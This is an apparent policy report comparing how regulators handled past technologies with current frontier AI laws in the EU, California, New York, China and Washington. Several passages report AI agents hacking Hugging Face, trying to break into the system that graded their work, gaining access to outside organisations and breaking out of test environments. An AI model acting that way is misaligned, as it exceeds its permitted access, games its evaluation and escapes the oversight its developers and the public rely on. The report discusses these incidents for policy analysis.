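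Testing before approval could not easily have revealed such problems. Rules California adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy driverless cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A driverless car as dangerous as a human driver would have about an 83% chance of finishing either 50,000-mile phase without an injury crash. The tests can catch frequent faults, but to deal with rare ones the DMV depends on crash reports and its power to suspend permits.

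### Social media

Facebook opened in 2004, and for most of the next two decades governments largely left social media companies alone. A 1996 American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It helped the early internet grow, and legislators could hardly have foreseen how teenagers would be using their phones by 2016.

Social media companies knew more than anyone else about the effects of their products. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which staff had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. Outside researchers could not settle the matter because they had neither the company's data nor the power to demand it. They still disagree about how much harm social media does.

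Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess risks to users, remove illegal material and protect children from content such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. When age checks began in July 2025, visits from Britain to the largest pornography site fell by almost half within weeks. But downloads of VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped at the same time, so some of the missing visitors had only hidden their location. These figures do not yet show whether British children are safer.

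In December 2025, Australia banned children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. Platforms that systematically fail to keep them out can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government plans to double the maximum. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the regulator's first results. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, while the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%.

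The number of account holders fell by about a fifth, but the number of users fell by only about a twentieth. These figures may be too high or too low. Part of the fall could be seasonal, because December includes the start of Australia's summer holidays and March is in term time. Children might also be less willing to admit to using a banned service.

University of Newcastle researchers in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found even less change. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some had fake accounts, and others borrowed one from a friend or relative. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. It rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover, so the ban may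 have prevented a similar rise among younger users, but the sample is too small to be sure.

The regulator blames weak age checks, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Many of the checks relied only on a user's stated age or a photograph. By March, the regulator was investigating five large platforms. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, which some had feared the ban would increase.

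The Australian government compares its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable, since teenagers still drink and few people think the age limit is pointless. But websites can't look at their customers as a shopkeeper can, so they have to ask everyone for proof of age, including adults who would rather not give it. Three months is too short to judge a law meant to change habits, but the results so far are what Collingridge would have expected, since more than half of Australian children already had accounts when the ban began.

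### Comparing the five cases

| Technology | Who held the knowledge? | When did officials act? | What could they compel? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Mostly university scientists | 1976, before any known harm | Safety rules for funded laboratories | Months of delay and expensive laboratories | No known outbreak, but probably less danger than scientists feared |
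| Medicines | Drug companies, which must share trial data | Before sale, under laws passed after disasters | Proof of safety and effect | Fewer new drugs, and later ones | 1,051 older products judged ineffective; some rare harms missed |
| Aviation | Manufacturers | Before sale, but after two crashes for the MAX | Approval, inspection and grounding | Slow certification; a 20-month grounding | Far fewer deaths per flight; 346 deaths on the MAX |
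| Driverless cars | Operating companies | 22 days after the Cruise accident; 6 days after Waymo's first November incident | Crash reports; immediate loss of permits | Lost rides and investment | Unsafe operations stopped quickly |
| Social media | Platforms | About two decades after Facebook opened | Age checks, information and fines | Privacy and inconvenience for users | Small early changes in Australia; unclear in Britain |

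The power to stop a company seems necessary, but it isn't enough. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. The DMV could not act properly on the Cruise accident until it had the whole video, which it got because another agency happened to know the video existed. Regulators did better when companies had to produce evidence that others could check, as with drug trials, or when the knowledge was never secret, as in genetic engineering. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators can help for the same reason, but the chemical industry, nuclear power and banking show that their usefulness depends heavily on whom they answer to.

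Fines appear to matter less to companies than permission to operate. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine but also lost permission to run its service, and regulators grounded a whole fleet of Boeing planes. But social media companies keep operating while regulators investigate, so they lose little from each month of delay.

Rules also work better when regulators can correct them. NIH loosened its guidelines when the danger turned out to be smaller than expected, and the DMV tightened Waymo's permit when a fault recurred. Both agencies acted without waiting for a legislature. Mistakes also do less harm when a rule is narrow. If a freeway ban turns out to be unnecessary, Waymo will have lost some business and its passengers some time.

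Five cases chosen because they are famous can't prove any of this, and other cases could suggest different lessons. Online shopping in the United States grew under light regulation with few disasters, and critics of nuclear regulation argue that it made a fairly safe source of energy too expensive. People seldom write histories of unregulated technologies that did no harm. The five cases also differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered. Social media rules have had less effect than drug rules, which might be because they came late, because platforms need no approval, because speech has legal protection, or because teenagers are good at evading restrictions. Nobody can test what would have happened in the 1960s without the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

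Aviation regulators have also had a century to learn, while the Australian results cover only three months. A study done three months after the first aircraft rule would probably have been just as discouraging.

### How frontier AI differs

AI changes faster than any of the other five technologies. Boeing worked on the 737 MAX for more than five years before the FAA approved it, and most of the aircraft was an old design that both already knew. Four months was already a long wait for METR's review of Anthropic's July models. An AI regulator that wanted to copy the FDA would need much faster tests or some power to make developers wait for the results.

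It would also have to begin earlier. Pre-market approval works for medicines because a drug in a warehouse harms nobody, but an AI model can be dangerous before its release. Genetic engineering is the better precedent here because NIH regulated experiments as well as any resulting products. Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria have rough equivalents in AI, such as cutting a model off from the internet or limiting what it can do without human approval. But NIH could match its rules to a known list of microbes, while AI developers can't yet reliably tell which models need the strictest containment. Some internal models have already broken out of test environments.

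Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to overseeing AI than it was for cars. A driver on the freeway filmed the Waymo trying to pass the police, and passers-by in San Francisco could have seen the Cruise accident. An unreleased AI model runs in a private data centre, out of public view. Officials would learn of a near miss only if the company reported it, an employee spoke out or an evaluator was there to notice it. California's gap in mileage data could easily recur in AI. If a company reported ten dangerous incidents but not how many tasks its agents had carried out, nobody could tell whether the agents were becoming safer.

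AI is easier to control in other ways. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, compared with the hundreds of laboratories that could splice genes by the late 1970s. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer within hours, while Boeing had to modify hundreds of aircraft one by one. A developer cannot do this with a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

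The most serious difference is that aviation became safe by learning from accidents. Investigators studied wreckage, regulators changed the rules, and the next flights were a little safer. That method might well work for AI-assisted fraud or small cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face incident was the kind of low-harm warning that regulators in other fields would have been glad to get. But it requires accidents that leave most people alive and the technology still under control, so it cannot work for a permanent loss of control. No amount of testing without a catastrophe can rule one out either, just as testing a drug on 3,000 patients can't rule out a reaction that affects one in 10,000.

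Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions favours some caution here, since a government can lift a pause but can't undo an extinction. But caution can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a cure, and rules can become as entrenched as technologies. NIH dropped most of its restrictions within about six years, but Congress has kept the requirement to prove that drugs work for more than sixty, and economists still argue about how serious its drawbacks are. A legislature that wanted AI rules to be easier to drop could give them an expiry date, so that their supporters would have to show that they were still needed.

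## What have governments done about advanced AI so far?

Three sets of rules bind developers of frontier AI in December 2026: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's regulations on generative AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American think tank AEI. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, and Amodei's five principles remain a proposal.

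| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Document every model; test the most powerful ones and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Formal demands for information; no known fine |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
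| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers | Similar, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| China's generative AI rules | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for most chatbots; labels on AI content | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Frequent removal of products |

### The EU's first demands for information

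The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but nobody could punish a company for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to withdraw the model from the market.

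Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOPs, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not delay those for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). General-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but few of them are still at the frontier.

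Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. A voluntary arrangement might have left the office with no further recourse, but under the Act a company can be fined solely for refusing to answer or for giving inaccurate information.

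*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Most of its duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, but an agent that escapes from a test may be running on an unreleased model. If the companies win that argument, the EU's rules, like rules that apply only at the point of sale, will largely miss incidents involving unreleased models. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a report that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

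### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. A voluntary promise has legal force for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law offers little protection against a company that openly drops an inconvenient promise.

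The law does cover some risks before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on critical incidents, without naming the companies.

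A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
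3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, which rules out the first three categories of reportable incident. The fourth is closer because the agents tried to break into the system that graded their work, but the state would have had to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

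Late changes to the bill helped create this gap. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that these changes limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It might have covered the attack, though OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased.

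*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends SB 53's general approach. It argues that governments that act too early may entrench bad rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed, so the first laws should produce evidence for later ones. That is sensible, but a law can't produce evidence about incidents that nobody has to report. The paper accepts that California needs better information about serious incidents and stronger outside evaluation.

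The $1 million penalty is also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general has so far left the accusation unresolved.

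### New York's weaker second draft

New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual independent audits. The amendments removed both rules and the protection for whistleblowers, and reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

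New York still improved on California in some ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They will also pay fees towards a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office can write further rules without new legislation. Because it has its own income and rulemaking power, the office could correct a gap like the one in SB 53 much faster, if it hires people who understand the reports.

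### China checks what chatbots say

China has the closest thing to pre-market approval for AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that includes most public chatbots. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had registered 302 services.

A Chinese technical standard explains how companies should test their models. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern content, such as attacks on the political system, discrimination and false information, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking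 into computers.

Officials enforce these rules vigorously. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, they acted against more than 3,500 AI products. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the rules do little to stop developers losing control of a model during training or testing. The rules also don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither offers its models in mainland China.

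### Washington after the September warnings

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported, three days after Amodei's first essay, that President Trump and congressional leaders were in no hurry to act on the September warnings. On 29 September, when six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation.

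Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and a single objection defeats such a request. Belmore (2026) confirms this in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, citing Warner's office.

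The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Because the access deadline was tied to the release date, a company could have used a new model internally before the board saw it.

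Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and said he was working with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it reasonable to worry about giving one department too much power. But judges could review the board's decisions without replacing the board, and they would need its experts to explain the evidence.

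The objection blocked a shortcut for passing the bill, and the Senate never voted on the bill itself. Two weeks earlier, Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, had failed in the same way (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). These defeats are therefore weak evidence of how many senators support regulation. The two parties' failure to agree on a text is a better sign of the difficulty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month.

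That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which the White House has sought to do for some time. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court acts. In the House, the draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The public can't judge what the administration would put in place of state rules, because its AI framework was still secret in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

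### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In early October, AI industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House, according to Gold (2026) in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*.

The most immediate change will be new committee chairs, including a Democrat who will replace Cruz at the Commerce Committee. Committees can demand documents and make executives testify under oath, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Members of Congress could then question Altman under oath about the Hugging Face attack.

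Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would need many Republican votes. Hawley, one of the few Republicans to support mandatory testing before release, opposes the antitrust exemption the companies want. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, but also that few people had voted based on AI outside some local contests. Republicans worried about their seats therefore have only a modest reason to defy Trump on AI.

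### Using laws that already exist

Regulators and plaintiffs can act against AI companies without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could be expensive and could force the company to change how it designs its models.

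The FTC's investigation may obtain information that no other American agency has demanded. It could also be another way to punish a company the president dislikes, though the FTC is investigating OpenAI too. So far the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages, according to Tech Policy Press. Courts know how to handle cases like these, in which a released product allegedly hurt people. Such lawsuits can make chatbots safer without reducing the risk from an unreleased model.

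On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious suit in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

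### How a warning becomes evidence

American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and used to prove that what it says is true. They make an exception for a defendant's own statements. Amodei speaks for Anthropic as its chief executive, so a plaintiff can use his essays against the company.

Suppose that an Anthropic agent broke into a hospital's computers in April 2027 and the hospital sued for negligence. It would have to prove, among other things, that:

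1. Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of harm.
2. Anthropic did not take reasonable care to prevent it.
3. That failure caused the hospital's losses.

Amodei's September essay would help the hospital with the first point, because he predicted attacks by runaway agents within six to twelve months. It would not prove the other two, for which the hospital would still need to know what precautions the company took and how the agent got in. If the hospital won, the essay might also help it get punitive damages. In California, these can require proof that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety, and the company could hardly deny knowing about a danger it had described in public.

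Anthropic could cite the same essay and its embedded evaluators in its defence, as evidence that it took the danger seriously. Courts generally refuse to treat safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but this rule doesn't cover warnings given before the accident.

Public Citizen's case is harder to win than the hospital's would be. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair practices law must show that they have already lost money or property, and a possible future catastrophe has not caused such a loss. A judge may also doubt that a court should decide how fast an industry develops. The leaders' warnings show that they recognise a danger, but that doesn't prove building the models is illegal.

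The legal risk makes public warnings somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because a company that issues one helps its future opponents in court. The same risk could also lead lawyers to make executives say less, which would be bad for a public that depends on them for information. But silence and reassurance also carry legal risks. The state suits against OpenAI concern reassuring statements, and SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

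### The Manchester Compact and a US-China hotline

Britain has no law that specifically binds frontier developers. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", the global pact that Hassabis endorsed. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come first.

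Countries are more willing to sign an international agreement that starts with principles. In 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but it imposed no duties on companies. A British law would cover fewer companies than an international agreement, but unlike a set of principles, it could give Britain's own testers a right to see models.

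The Chinese government responded coldly to Amodei's first essay. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and that China has no plans to slow down. But the head of China's security ministry, Chen Yixin, warned about cyber threats from AI. Chinese officials may therefore care about some of the same dangers while rejecting an American plan to slow development.

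A US-China hotline for AI incidents needs much less agreement than a slowdown. It lets officials in each capital tell the other what has happened, as Washington and Moscow have been able to do since 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American company's agents accidentally attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation could keep China from treating it as a deliberate attack. But a hotline doesn't restrict any developer, and officials can only pass on what they know, so if a company hides an incident from its own government, the other government won't hear about it either.

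### Who can test the models?

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that can examine frontier models. This information is mostly from 2025, and the bodies may have grown since.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | By agreement with the company |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A few dozen | Up to $10 million set aside for 2026 | By agreement with the company |
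| EU AI Office | More than 125, many of whom do other work | €46.5 million at its launch | By legal demand, backed by fines |

The British institute probably has the most testers, but it can't make a company cooperate. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, its latest model in September 2026, for testing there. Amodei was calling for more outside scrutiny around that time. The EU can demand a model but has fewer specialists to examine it.

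All three budgets are small compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation. Together, the two companies expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year, which is more than four times the British institute's annual budget and 40 times the American figure.

Companies also hire the people who know how to write and apply the rules. One contributor to Singer and colleagues' study of SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. Another contributor joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles the incident reports. California has to compete for this expertise with the companies it oversees.

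### New laws and new models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after White described Mythos 5.1 as the company's latest model. The table compares a release every two months with the time laws took to go from introduction to taking effect. For the AI Act, the period ends when the EU could enforce the duties for general-purpose models.

| Law | Introduced | In effect | Time | Releases at one every two months |
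|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 31 |
| EU AI Omnibus | November 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 11 |

The first draft of the AI Act came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so it had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later. The EU can move much faster when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It helped that a deadline was approaching and that many businesses wanted the delay the Omnibus offered. In New York, just amending the RAISE Act took from January to March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

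A law can cover new AI models without being amended each time, just as aviation law covers new aircraft. SB 53's duties apply to each new model above its threshold, and a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Any update still requires the legislature to act, whereas New York's new office can write rules itself.

Testing, on the other hand, must be repeated for each model. If four companies each released a model every eight weeks and Warner's board took the full 45 days to examine each one, it would have about three models under review at any time (4 × 45 ÷ 56 = 3.2). A few dozen people might manage that if the tests were mostly automated, but they would have little time to investigate a model that behaved strangely.
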